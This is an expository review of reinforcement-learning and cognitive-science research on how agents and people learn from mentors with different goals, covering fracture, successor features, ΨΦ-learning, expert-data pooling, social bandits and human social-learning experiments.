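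Guidance works best when the augmented region links the explored region to something the observer values. In the shortcut maze, the mentor's path at first connected to neither the region the observer had explored nor its goal, so it didn't help until the observer had found the goal itself. Scattered observations are also less useful than a continuous path, because one gap can stop the value of a distant goal from reaching the region the observer has explored.

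Differences in objectives can create such gaps. Several neighbouring disputed states form a disputed region, and an observer that enters one has to manage without useful guidance until it comes out. Price and Boutilier measure the depth of these regions with a quantity they call fracture:

Φ = (1/|D|) Σₛ minₜ M(s, t)

Here D is the set of disputed states, |D| is their number, s runs over D, and t runs over the undisputed states. M(s, t) is the number of steps on the shortest path the observer can take from s to t. Fracture is the average distance from a disputed state to the nearest state where the two agents agree. In the corridor, the junction is the only disputed state and A is one step away, so Φ = 1. If the agents disagreed at every step of a long passage, the average distance would be greater, and the observer would have to find more of the way by itself.

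Price and Boutilier tested whether fracture predicts how hard it is to learn from a mentor. They built four scenarios in which the route from start to goal repeatedly split into an upper and a lower path of equal length. The mentor had learned to avoid penalties on the lower paths, so it always took the upper ones. The observer's penalties were on the upper paths, so it needed to take the lower ones. In the scenario with the least fracture, the paths soon rejoined and the agents shared most of the route. In the scenario with the most, the separate paths were long and contained most of the states. Price and Boutilier adjusted the penalties so that an ordinary learner would need about the same number of steps in each scenario, then counted how many of ten runs ended with the observer taking only the lower paths.

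| Exploration setting | Fracture 0.5 | Fracture 1.7 | Fracture 3.5 | Fracture 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 70% | – | – | – |
| 0.005 | 90% | 0% | – | – |
| 0.001 | – | 80% | – | – |
| 0.0005 | – | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.0001 | – | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.00005 | – | – | – | 100% |
| 0.00001 | – | – | – | 100% |

Price and Boutilier conclude that an observer needs to explore more when fracture is higher. But success generally rises as the setting they label "observer initial exploration rate" falls, which would mean that less exploration works better if the label is accurate. The paper doesn't define the setting further. It is probably the speed at which exploration fades, in which case a smaller number means more exploration overall and the results support the conclusion. The sizes of the numbers also suggest this, because an observer that started with an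 exploration rate of 0.00001 would make about one random move in 100,000 and could hardly discover anything.

The lowest fracture value, 0.5, is also puzzling. Every disputed state is at least one step from an undisputed one, so the formula can't give a value that low. An average over all states, with the undisputed ones counted as zero, could. It would also fit Price and Boutilier's remark that fracture is low in the first scenario partly because the shared path is long, since the length of that path makes no difference in the printed formula. The order of the scenarios is clear enough, but the numbers can't safely be compared with fracture values calculated from the formula for another environment.

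### Settling for the mentor's policy

The failed runs show the main risk for an observer whose goals differ from the mentor's. In theory, the observer explores long enough to find its own best policy, but designers often make exploration fade quickly so that it can benefit early from what the mentor has shown it. The observer then rates the mentor's route, which it knows well, above a better route that nobody has tried.

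Suppose the observer returns to the mouth of the corridor after each trip. On the first trip it turns at random at the junction with probability 0.2, and half of its random turns go right. If that probability falls by 10 per cent after every trip, the observer makes an average of only one random right turn over an unlimited number of trips. The chance that it never makes one is about 36 per cent. In that case it may keep turning left forever and get a value of 9 on arrival instead of 10. An observer that turns right once or twice would still prefer the mentor's move under the 5σ penalty.

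A slower schedule removes the problem in principle. If the probability of a random turn is 0.2/n on trip n, the observer is certain to turn right eventually. But there is still a 47 per cent chance that it hasn't done so after 1,000 trips, and a 24 per cent chance after a million. The long-run guarantee may therefore be of little use to an observer with limited time to learn.

Price and Boutilier reply that in an environment hard enough to make imitation worthwhile, a lone learner would probably not have found the better policy either, and that a workable policy is better than none. This is a good answer for the 25 × 25 maze, where the control spent 20,000 steps without reaching the goal. It is less convincing for the split-path scenarios, where an ordinary learner with enough exploration could find the best route. In their view, how much the observer explores beyond what it needs to reconstruct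 the mentor's policy should depend on how likely it thinks that policy is to be good enough by the observer's own standard.

*A Bayesian Approach to Imitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Price and Boutilier, 2003) presents a later version of the method that smoothly combines the observer's prior knowledge, its own experience and its observations of the mentor, instead of choosing between two estimates at each state. The paper reports that this makes exploration more effective.

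### What the observer has to know and see

Implicit imitation requires the observer to know its own reward in every state, including states it has never visited. Otherwise it couldn't tell how much reward the mentor's path would bring it. Price and Boutilier suggest relaxing this requirement by having the observer learn which features of a state bring it reward and look for those features in the states the mentor visits. They also suggest combining their method with inverse reinforcement learning when the observer believes its rewards are partly related to the mentor's. Later researchers developed methods that learn from the mentor's behaviour and also infer its preferences.

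The observer must also see the mentor's state at every step and be able to match it to a state of its own. A real observer often loses sight of the mentor, and might have to decide whether to follow it around a corner to keep learning. What the mentor can see also matters, at least to an observer that copies it, because a mentor with better eyesight may safely take a route that is dangerous for an observer that can't see the hazards.

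Finally, the method fails if the agents get in each other's way. If the corridor were too narrow for two, the mentor's moves would depend on where the observer stood, and the observer could no longer treat them as facts about the building. In 2019, Borsa and Heess studied a learner that shared its environment with another agent. The learner never builds a model of the other agent and sees only the effects of that agent's actions, but it has a reason to pay attention because the other agent's behaviour is correlated with the learner's rewards. Price and Boutilier expected competition to add another difficulty, because a mentor that knows it is being watched may disguise its goal.

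## Separating shared features from each agent's preferences

In implicit imitation, an observer learns the layout of the world from a mentor and ignores the mentor's preferences. An observer with several mentors can often learn more by assuming they all respond to the same features of the world but care about them to different degrees. For example, drivers on one road all react to their speed, their lane and the gap to the car in front, but a driver in a hurry gives most weight to speed and a nervous one to the gap. If the observer can work out what the features are, it can replace the drivers' weights with its own.

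### Rewards as features times weights

Write φ(s) for the list of features in state s and w for an agent's preference vector, the list of its weights. As in Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, the agent's reward is the weighted sum

R(s) = φ(s)·w = φ₁(s)w₁ + φ₂(s)w₂ + ...

Barreto and colleagues point out that any reward can be written in this form, since a designer could always make the reward one of the features. The main assumption is that one short list of features works for many agents. In one of their examples, a firm has a stable production line but sells at changing prices. The goods are the features and the prices are the weights, so a change in prices alters what the firm should make but not how it makes each good.

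The successor features of a policy π, written ψ^π(s, a), are expected discounted feature totals like those that Abbeel and Ng's apprentice matched, but for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows π. Weighting them gives the policy's value:

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)·w

Here Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following policy π. Successor features obey a Bellman equation in which each feature serves as a reward, so any method that learns values can also learn them. Once an observer has a mentor's successor features, it can compute the value of the mentor's policy under its own preferences with a single multiplication.

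### Switching between two mentors

In a variant of the corridor example, two coins replace the sites. The red coin is two steps to the left of the junction, and the green coin is three steps to the right. An agent can step left, step right or stay, and a coin disappears when an agent takes it. The two features are picking up the red coin and picking up the green coin. A mentor with weights (1, 0) walks to the red coin and stops, while a mentor with weights (0, 1) walks to the green coin and stops. With a discount factor of 0.9, their successor features at the junction are (0.81, 0) and (0, 0.729).

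An observer with weights (1, 1) re-scores the red mentor's policy at 0.81 and the green mentor's at 0.729, so it goes left. After it takes the red coin, the red mentor's policy is worth nothing more to it. The green coin is now five steps away and the green mentor's policy is worth 0.59, so the observer turns round. Counted from the junction, it earns 0.81 + 0.48 = 1.29, more than it could have earned by copying either mentor throughout.

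Barreto and colleagues call this rule generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent takes the action a that maximises

maxᵢ ψⁱ(s, a)·w

where i runs over the known policies. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good, from every state, as the best of the policies it draws on. The reason is that the chosen action, followed by some mentor's policy, is worth at least as much as copying any one mentor from that state. Choosing again at the next state can keep that value or raise it, but can't lower it.

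| Observer's weights on red and green | Value of copying the red mentor | Value of copying the green mentor | Value of switching by the rule | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| −1 and 1 | −0.81 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| −1 and −1 | −0.81 | −0.73 | 0 | 0 |

The rule isn't always optimal. With weights of 1 and 1.2, the observer goes for the green coin first, although it would do better to collect the nearer red coin on the way. Each comparison assumes that the observer will follow a single mentor from the next step on, so it doesn't account for the observer switching mentors later.

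In the last row, both mentors pursue something the observer dislikes, and the rule still finds the best policy. The observer takes one step left. From there, its least bad option is to wait one step and then copy the green mentor, which is worth −0.59. That option is still the least bad at each later step, so the observer waits forever and never touches a coin.

These results depend on accurate successor features. If each estimated value is wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε in the corridor. The observer must also know what a mentor would do in places the mentor never visits. For example, the green mentor never stands where the red coin was, yet the observer relies on its policy there. The missing behavior is easy to fill in for a corridor, but in a large environment a learned model would have to extrapolate.

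### Recovering the features from behaviour

Barreto and colleagues' agent learned its successor features from its own experience on earlier tasks. An observer of unfamiliar agents doesn't know their features, weights or successor features. ΨΦ-learning, which Filos and colleagues proposed in 2021, estimates all three. It uses the mentors' states and actions, with each sequence labeled by mentor, and the learner's own states, actions and rewards.

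The method first fits each mentor's behaviour. It models mentor k as choosing actions with probability proportional to exp(Ψᵏ(s, a)·wᵏ), as in Boltzmann rationality, and adjusts Ψᵏ and wᵏ to make the mentor's recorded actions as probable as possible. This is behavioural cloning with the policy restricted to that form. A penalty on the weights encourages the fit to explain each mentor's behaviour with few features.

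The next step recovers the features. Ordinary temporal difference learning starts from rewards and works out values that are consistent with them. Filos and colleagues run this in reverse, which they call inverse temporal difference learning, and look for a set of features Φ, shared by all the mentors, such that

Φ(s, a) = Ψᵏ(s, a) − γΨᵏ(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the mentor's next state and action. The corridor shows why subtraction works. To the red mentor, its own policy is worth 0.81 at the junction, 0.9 one step on and 1 at the coin. The subtraction gives 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 at the junction, 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 at the next square and 1 at the coin, after which there is nothing left to collect. All of the reward turns out to lie at the coin.

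Behaviour alone doesn't determine the values this precisely. Filos and colleagues prove that the rewards recovered for each mentor are correct up to their scale and potential shaping, so every value may carry an unknown offset that depends on the state. When the learner compares two actions in the same state under one mentor's policy, both have the same offset, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But it could distort a comparison between two mentors, because their offsets may differ.

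The method fits a preference vector w for the learner and adjusts the shared features so that Φ(s, a)·w matches the rewards the learner has received. If the match were perfect everywhere, successor features consistent with Φ would give the true value of each mentor's policy to the learner, without any offset. But the learner has no rewards to check the match against in parts of the environment it has never visited.

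Finally, the learner acts by generalised policy improvement over all the mentors' successor features and its own, which it trains by ordinary reinforcement learning. It keeps two estimates of each set and uses the more pessimistic one, so it is less likely to act on an overestimate. It adds its new experience to the data, and the cycle repeats. If no mentor's policy scores well, the learner's own successor features give the highest value, and it learns much as it would have alone.

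*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026) uses re-scoring without recovering any features. An agent learns a model of its own rewards and applies it to the transitions it sees another agent make, to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. It then uses these estimates to adjust its own reward or its policy updates, to encourage cooperation. The paper notes that rare rewards make this difficult, since an agent that only cleans may stop seeing the rewards for apples. Such an agent would have little basis for estimating the value of picking apples.

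### How close a mentor has to be

Filos and colleagues bound how much the learner can lose on a task with preference vector w′, compared with the best policy for that task:

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [φ_max minⱼ‖w′ − wⱼ‖ + 2δᵣ + ‖w′‖δ_Ψ + δᵣ/(1 − γ)]

Here φ_max is the largest size of the feature vector, and ‖w′ − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the learner's weights and those of mentor j. The error δᵣ is the most that features times weights can differ from the true rewards, and δ_Ψ is the most that the estimated successor features can differ from the true ones. The learner does nearly as well as possible from the start if one mentor has similar preferences and the learned quantities are accurate. Without the error terms, the bound is the earlier one for copying a single mentor, with the difference in rewards expressed as a difference in weights.

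The bound is loose. For the observer rewarded for both coins, the nearest mentor's weights are a distance of 1 away, so the bound allows a loss of 20 in a world where the observer can earn at most 1.29. The observer loses nothing. The bound depends only on the nearest mentor, but the observer's gain came from combining two mentors. The bound is also sensitive to errors in the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in δᵣ adds 2.4 to the allowed loss. The highway experiments used a discount factor of 1, which makes the bound infinite, so the evidence for the method there comes from the tests.

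### Tests on roads, coins and fruit

In the highway simulator, the learner saw the states and actions of the five nearest cars. When these cars had the same goal as the learner, pure imitation learned fastest and ΨΦ-learning was competitive. When they stood still, imitation failed, but ΨΦ-learning did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. In the most realistic version, each car had its own preferred speed, lane and following distance, and ΨΦ-learning clearly did better than every alternative. It also did best in FruitBot, a game that the learner sees as raw pixels. One mentor in that game collected everything, another avoided the fruit and a third acted at random.

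Filos and colleagues also tested how well the method recovers the mentors' rewards. They trained a new agent on the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward it earned, scaled so that an agent trained on the true rewards scores 1. SQIL and GAIL are existing imitation methods.

| Method | Roundabout | Coin grid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| SQIL | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
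| GAIL | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Inverse temporal difference learning | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

The improvement was clear on the roundabout and modest on the coin grid. On FruitBot there was no gain over cloning, and every method earned little more than a third of the possible reward. The features recovered in the coin grid were easy to interpret, with one responding mostly to red coins, another to green and another to yellow.

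The learner's own practice also made it better at predicting the mentors. On the roundabout, the other cars took the first or second exit, while the learner had to take the third. Cloning predicted a little over 80 per cent of the other cars' actions in data it hadn't trained on, as did inverse temporal difference learning alone. Adding the learner's own experience raised accuracy to about 95 per cent. This is good evidence that the learner and the other cars shared the same features despite their different goals.

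When the learner was given new goals in the coin grid, ΨΦ-learning reached the maximum score on every task after one episode of practice, while the imitation learner needed 100. ΨΦ-learning only had to estimate four new weights from the rewards in that episode, whereas the imitation learner had to change its whole policy. Before any practice, ΨΦ-learning scored 0.2 when it had to avoid one colour and −0.4 when it had to avoid both, so switching between estimated policies was not enough on its own.

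Each of these results is an average of only three runs, which is enough to support large differences, such as one episode against 100, but not small ones, such as 0.77 against 0.73 on the coin grid.

ΨΦ-learning requires mentors that act in the same environment as the learner, respond to features that also matter to it, and pursue their goals reasonably well. The learner must also observe their actions, which implicit imitation does not require. If no mentor responds to something the learner cares about, the learner can learn about it only from its own rewards. The method needs a separate set of successor features for every mentor, so the resources it needs grow in proportion to the number of mentors. Filos and colleagues leave out strategic settings, where agents reason about each other's reasoning.

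### Pooling data where the mentors agree

Another way to use mentors with different preferences is to combine their data only in the states where they do the same thing. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) studies experts who balance the same objectives differently, such as a driver who favours speed and one who favours safety. It assumes every expert is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy would do better on one objective without doing worse on another. The two coin mentors aren't Pareto-optimal, because either could take the other coin afterwards without doing worse on its own aim.

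Training one clone on all the experts' data can produce a driver that is fast in some places and cautious in others for no good reason. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, some other policy beats the clone by at least 1/(3(1 − γ)) on every objective at once, even with unlimited data. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that gap is about 3.3, and the maximum possible value of any objective is 10. Training a separate clone for each expert avoids this problem but wastes data, because each clone learns from only one expert even in states where the experts agree.

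Their algorithm finds the states where two experts have taken different actions, removes those states from the common pool, and trains one clone per expert on the pool plus that expert's own data. The error for expert ℓ is at most

C × (number of agreed states)/(e(1 − γ)²N) + (number of disputed states)/(e(1 − γ)²N_ℓ)

where N is the size of all the data together, N_ℓ is the amount from expert ℓ, and e is about 2.718. C is the largest ratio, over the agreed states, between how often expert ℓ visits a state and how often the pooled data do. Suppose that there are 1,000 states, 50 of them disputed, and that the experts supply equal amounts of data and visit the agreed states equally often, so that C is 1. With two experts, the bound is about half of what separate training gives. With ten, it is about a seventh.

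The gain requires the experts to overlap in the states they visit as well as in the actions they take. If one of two experts regularly visits an agreed state that the other never reaches, C rises to N/N_ℓ and the bound is no better than for separate training. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that no method restricted to recorded data can avoid this dependence.

In three small simulated worlds, with 100 trials each, the single pooled clone never reached the set of Pareto-optimal policies. Separate clones reached it slowly, and the new algorithm reached it faster. For a simulated drone with continuous movement, the researchers pooled actions from nearby states, because two experts almost never visit exactly the same state. Heavy pooling helped when data were scarce but hurt performance overall when there were more data, because the other expert's actions were slightly wrong for the expert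 being copied.

The algorithm returns a copy of each expert but no policy for an observer with its own weights. That observer would still have to re-score the copies, and would need to know how much of each objective each copy achieves.

### Finding a useful mentor without modelling its goals

An observer may not know which of the agents around it have preferences similar to its own. In *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) study this problem in its simplest setting, a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and there are no states to move between. The observer sees which options the others choose but not the rewards they receive.

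The observer tracks the probability p(a) that option a is the best for it, judging by its own results. It also estimates how often each other agent chooses each option, q(a), giving more weight to recent choices. It then gives every agent a score

Z = Σₐ p(a) q(a)^(1/c)

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The score is high for an agent that chooses decisively and whose favourite option already looks promising to the observer. The observer also scores itself, using p in place of q. If another agent has the highest score, the observer chooses options in proportion to p(a)q(a)^(1/c). If it has the highest score itself, it relies on p alone.

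Suppose that c is 0.5 and that the observer gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that always takes the first option scores 0.5, one that always takes the third scores 0.2, and one that chooses at random scores 0.11. The observer scores 0.16, so it follows the agent that takes the first option. If that agent weren't there, the observer would follow the one that takes the third, which may have quite different tastes. Following that agent would give the observer more evidence about the third option. If the observer's probabilities then moved to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, the agent's score would drop to 0.05 and the observer's would rise to 0.36, so the observer would go back to learning alone.

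Mirzaei and colleagues prove that the observer eventually settles on its best option. In simulations with ten options, it did about as well as a solo learner when its only companion acted at random or always chose the observer's worst option. Another method, which assumes that other agents are probably good guides, did very badly in those cases but usually did better than the new method when the companion was a true expert. The new method also picked out one useful agent from a group with three opponents and two random agents, and it could learn faster by watching agents that were still learning.

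This method needs much less overlap than ΨΦ-learning, since one agent with the same favourite option as the observer is enough. When no agent shares the observer's favourite, the observer may for a while follow one that prefers the observer's second-best option, and Mirzaei and colleagues say the method needs improvement in such groups. The method also doesn't use a consistently bad guide to learn which options to avoid.

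A learner can discover that kind of use for itself. Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, put a learner in rooms with a teacher that knew where the goal was. The learner received reward only for reaching the goal, but it learned to find the teacher and follow it. It could do this even in a nine-room layout it had never seen. But when the researchers removed the teacher, the learner often waited in its starting room. They fixed this by hiding the teacher more and more often during training.

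In those tests the learner and the teacher had the same goal. The preprint also mentions a preliminary study with opposed goals and gives its results in an appendix. The published version, Borsa, Heess and colleagues' *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2019), describes an experiment of this kind. Two fruits looked identical to the learner, but the teacher could tell them apart. One was worth 1 to the learner and −1 to the teacher, and the other was the reverse. A learner with memory learned to watch which fruit the teacher approached and take the other one.

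The learner succeeded because the teacher's interests were always opposed to its own. Their goals did not have to overlap, but the relationship between them had to be stable. If the teacher were an opponent with probability q and an ally otherwise, taking the other fruit would be worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average. At q = 0.5, the learner could infer nothing from the teacher's choice. An observer that separated goals from features could do better by first working out which kind of teacher it had.

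### A test in an open world

An agent may not benefit from watching an expert, even when they share the same goals. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, built a multi-agent version of a game similar to Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as collecting wood, making tools and mining coal. All agents earned the same rewards for these achievements. The researchers trained new agents alongside trained experts and varied whether the new agents could see the experts. The experts were always present, so the new agents could use any tables the experts built in every condition.

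Agents averaged 15.44 achievements per episode when they couldn't see an expert and 14.44 when they could. Adding a training task in which agents predicted what the others would do brought the average back to 15.44. Ye and colleagues conclude that agents trained with existing methods did not benefit from observation in this environment.

The experiment was unlikely to detect an effect because the experts averaged only 15.84 achievements, and even a learner that matched them would have gained just 0.4. Ye and colleagues measure social learning as the learner's gain divided by the expert's score, averaged over one condition in which the expert stays visible and another in which it disappears after 50 steps. A learner that equalled the expert in both would have scored about 0.025, less than the margin of error of about 0.08. A much better expert might have given a different result.

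The agents also spent little time within sight of each other. When the researchers rewarded them for staying close, they did so but collected fewer achievements, probably because following another agent left less time for exploring and gathering resources. They could still benefit from what other agents built, without having to watch or imitate them. In a separate test with four agents learning from scratch, more than 90 per cent of the crafting tables they used had been built by another agent.

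## How people learn from others whose goals differ

People often take guidance from others who want something different, as when a diner in an unfamiliar city reads reviews by people with other tastes. But most experiments on how adults learn from each other have given everyone the same rewards, so participants could do well by copying. More recent experiments give participants different rewards from the agents they watch.

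### Other people's results as weaker evidence

In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward* (2024), Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues had people search for rewards in groups of four. Each person had 14 clicks on a separate grid of 121 tiles. Because neighbouring tiles gave similar rewards, a high-reward tile was likely to have others nearby. The correlation between any two people's grids was about 0.6, so their high-reward areas tended to overlap but their best tiles differed. Everyone could see where the others clicked and what rewards they received, so nobody had to infer anyone's preferences.

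The researchers compared four models of how people might search. All four estimate each tile's reward from results at nearby tiles, add a bonus for tiles whose reward is uncertain, and favour the tile with the highest total. They differ in how they use a companion's result.

| Model | Use of a companion's result | Effect when a companion finds a rich tile |
|---|---|---|
| Asocial learning | None | None |
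| Decision biasing | Makes tiles that companions have just chosen more likely choices | Favours that tile, as it would if the tile were poor |
| Value shaping | Moves the tile's value towards the companion's result | Favours that tile only |
| Social generalisation | Counts the result as a noisier version of one's own | Favours that tile and the tiles around it |

Social generalisation adds an amount of noise, ε, to each companion's result. If a companion's tile yields one unit more than average and the observer knows nothing else, the observer's estimate for the same tile on its own grid rises by 1/(1 + ε). For a tile d steps away, the model multiplies this increase by exp(−d²/2λ²), where λ measures how far similarity extends. On these grids λ was 2, so the estimate for an adjacent tile should rise by 88 per cent as much.

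Witt and colleagues first let the models compete in simulated evolution. They repeatedly drew four agents from a population of 100, had them do the task and copied the highest scorer into the next generation, with occasional mutations. Within 500 generations, social generalisation took over every population, including those that began without it. In further simulations, it also won when the correlation between agents' rewards was as low as 0.2. It tied with value shaping when the agents had identical rewards and one was an expert.

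The noise setting evolved to about 3.3, so each result from a companion moved the estimate by 23 per cent of the result's size. A correlation of 0.6 would justify moving it by 60 per cent after a single result. The heavier discount probably works better because the model treats every difference between companions as independent noise, although two people whose rewards differ at one tile are likely to differ in the same way at the next. A setting of 3.3 is therefore best for this model, but another method might learn more from the same information.

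In the first experiment, with 128 people, social generalisation fitted people's choices best overall. People chose a companion's exact tile more often when it was better, and their choices of adjacent tiles rose even faster, a pattern that only social generalisation predicts. But among the people it fitted best, the noise setting averaged 12.6, so a companion's result moved their estimates by only about 7 per cent. Those who relied more on others earned more. Witt and colleagues suggest that working out the ideal discount may take more effort than it is worth, and that people turn to others mainly when their own results are poor.

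The researchers then lowered the correlation to 0.1 and gave 156 new people the same instructions. The asocial learning model now fitted best, so the instructions alone can't explain why people had used each other's results when the correlation was 0.6.

A third experiment, with 132 people, alternated group rounds with solo rounds in which nobody could see the others. People earned more in the group rounds and explored uncertain tiles less, perhaps because they could learn from their companions' clicks instead. Even in the solo rounds, people searched closer to companions who had just earned a lot, because their rich areas overlapped. This effect was only about a quarter stronger in the group rounds, so shared surroundings can easily look like social learning.

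The evidence for social generalisation is weaker at the individual level. Across the two experiments with a correlation of 0.6, it was the best model for 110 of 260 people, more than any other model but fewer than half. In the first experiment, decision biasing predicted choices almost as well, with an average error score of 357.2 against 356.9 for social generalisation. The adjacent tiles support social generalisation more strongly than this tiny difference does.

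### Whom to copy

Witt and colleagues gave each person three companions who were equally useful on average. An observer in everyday life can often choose among mentors whose preferences vary. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, start from a formula for the expected reward from copying a mentor:

E[Rₒ(τₘ)] ∝ sim(Uₒ, Uₘ) × E[Rₘ(τₘ)]

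Here τₘ is the path the mentor takes, Rₒ and Rₘ are the rewards that path brings to the observer and the mentor, and Uₒ and Uₘ are their preferences. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The second factor is the mentor's competence, or how well it does by its own standard. The first is similarity, which Taylor-Davies and colleagues calculate by adding up, over all features i,

|Uₒᵢ − 0.5| × (1 − |Uₒᵢ − Uₘᵢ|)

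Each preference lies between 0 and 1, and 0.5 means indifference. Suppose an observer scores 1 for yellow over green and 0.5 for circles over triangles. A mentor that also scores 1 for yellow over green has a similarity of 0.5, whatever its preference between circles and triangles, and a mentor that scores 0 for yellow over green has a similarity of 0. The formula therefore leaves out disagreements about features the observer is indifferent to.

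Multiplying similarity by competence is reasonable when goals overlap, but it fails when they are opposed. Similarity can't fall below 0, so greater competence never lowers the predicted reward. Yet for an observer with opposed rewards, the mentor's skill is a reason not to copy it. In the corridor, this observer gets −10 from copying a mentor that reaches A, but 0 from copying one too incompetent to leave the corridor.

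To use the formula, people must work out what mentors prefer. In the first experiment, 150 people earned more for gems of one colour, yellow or purple. They watched two simulated agents, one that always chose yellow and one that always chose purple. The gems were then hidden, and participants saw which path each agent took before choosing their own. They followed the agent that shared their preference on 126 of 144 paths (87.5 per cent).

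The second experiment, with another 150 people, tested whether people could extend this to strangers. Items varied in colour and shape, but only one of these features affected a participant's points. The simulated agents were reddish or bluish, and each colour group tended to share a preference. Participants, who had not been told about the groups, watched some members of each group choose visible items, then saw one new member of each go to a mystery box. In the table, "red" means the group that shared the participant's preference, if one did.

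| Did the groups differ on the feature that mattered? | Participant's own colour | Paths that followed the red agent |
|---|---|---|
| No | Grey | 52.5% |
| No | Red | 47.5% |
| Yes | Grey | 79.0% |
| Yes | Red | 78.4% |
| Yes | Blue | 69.2% |

If people copied their own group, they would prefer red in the second row and blue in the last. In fact, people showed no clear preference in the second row and mostly followed red in the last, although their own colour may have discouraged some of them from doing so. Taylor-Davies and colleagues note that Montrey and Shultz found a bias towards one's own group when colours were arbitrary and everyone had the same rewards. The second row comes from only 30 people, so it can rule out a strong bias but not a mild one.

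A participant could have passed this test by counting their agreements with each group and following the group with more. The third experiment, with 60 people, was designed to rule out this strategy. Each participant shared one group's colour preference and the other group's shape preference, and knew before each choice whether the hidden items differed in colour or in shape. Participants switched between groups accordingly, following the appropriate agent on 61 to 76 per cent of paths. Someone using a single count would have followed the same group every time. Keeping separate counts for colour and shape would work as well as inferring preferences. Taylor-Davies and colleagues did not test that possibility because they regard it as much the same idea.

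They also tested whether people were following simpler habits, such as taking the nearest item, alternating directions or copying whichever agent moved first or last. In the second experiment, where the groups were relevant, their model fitted most people better than any of these habits did. In the third, it was the best fit for more people than any rival was.

All of the simulated agents were equally competent, so these experiments test only the similarity half of the formula. *Whom Do We Prefer to Learn From in Observational Reinforcement Learning?* reports on the other half. Most participants preferred to learn from individuals who chose consistently, and they tended to imitate actions. Those who preferred more erratic individuals relied more on observing others' rewards. An erratic mentor tries more options, so an observer who doesn't intend to copy it can learn more from it. Neither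 set of experiments shows what people do when the most skilled mentor has different preferences from their own.

### When watching is worth the cost

An observer also has to decide how long to watch. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, using a game in which players had to reach a treasure chest. Coloured barriers blocked some chests. To pass a barrier, a player needed an amulet of the same colour, which only one of several wizards held. Players lost 3 points for each step they took, 5 for asking a wizard, and 1 for each step they watched another agent take. The agents did not affect each other, and each had its own chest to reach.

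The researchers' model compares the cost of exploring alone with the expected cost of watching first:

Q = Σᵢ pᵢ(c·Tᵢ + Cᵢ)

Each i is a hypothesis about the other agent's goal and its beliefs about the amulet, with probability pᵢ. Tᵢ is the number of steps the observer would need to watch before the amulet's location became clear or the hypothesis proved wrong. Watching one step costs c, and finishing the task afterwards costs Cᵢ. In the model, the agent usually takes efficient steps towards its goal, so each step changes the probabilities. The observer watches one more step if Q is lower than the cost of going alone, then repeats the comparison.

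Suppose a player must bring an amulet back to the start from one of two wizards, who are four steps away in opposite directions. The player loses 12 + 5 + 12 = 29 points by going to the correct wizard first and 58 by going to the wrong one first, so guessing loses 43.5 points on average. An expert knows where the amulet is, but it may instead want a chest that has no barrier. If the expert needs the amulet, watching it for six steps shows the player where to go, and the total loss is 35 points. If it doesn't, the player learns this after three steps and still has to guess, for an average total loss of 46.5 points. Watching is therefore better than guessing immediately only if the chance that the expert needs the amulet is above about 26 per cent.

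As printed, Ying and colleagues' formula for going alone adds up the cost of visiting every remaining wizard, even though a player would stop after finding the amulet. In this example it gives 58 instead of 43.5, and the model would watch whenever that chance was above about 12 per cent. The formula should therefore make the model watch too often.

The researchers recruited 321 people for the four experiments and kept 298 after excluding unusually low scorers. The first experiment had one expert and one chest. The second had three chests, so participants had to infer the expert's goal. The third added another expert, and the fourth replaced one expert with a novice that had to search for the amulet itself. The researchers set all of the model's parameters in advance and compared it with versions that lacked one or both of its main parts. The table gives the correlation between predicted and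 actual watching, with a separate figure for each agent where there were two.

| Version of the model | One expert, one chest | One expert, three chests | Two experts | Expert and novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 and 0.93 | 0.90 and 0.95 |
| Without inferring goals and beliefs | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.61 and 0.36 | 0.57 and 0.33 |
| Without weighing costs | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.47 and 0.27 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
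| Without either | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.40 and 0.25 | 0.24 and −0.41 |

A correlation can be high even if a model predicts far too little watching in every case, so the researchers also measured concordance, which equals 1 only if the predicted and observed amounts are the same. Across all four experiments, the full model had a concordance of 0.89, while no reduced version exceeded 0.21.

The version that didn't weigh costs kept watching even when the wizards were so close that asking them cost less. The version that didn't infer goals either watched until the agent reached its first wizard or didn't watch at all, so it couldn't stop early when the agent's route had already made the answer clear. With two experts, the version that didn't weigh costs roughly identified the more useful one to watch, but still watched the other for too long. Only the full model divided its watching between the two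 much as people did.

The clearest evidence that people don't simply watch the most knowledgeable agent is when they chose to watch the novice. They did so when there were few wizards and the novice stood near one, because its next move after asking that wizard would show whether the wizard had the amulet. When there were many wizards, ruling one out helped little, so people watched the expert.

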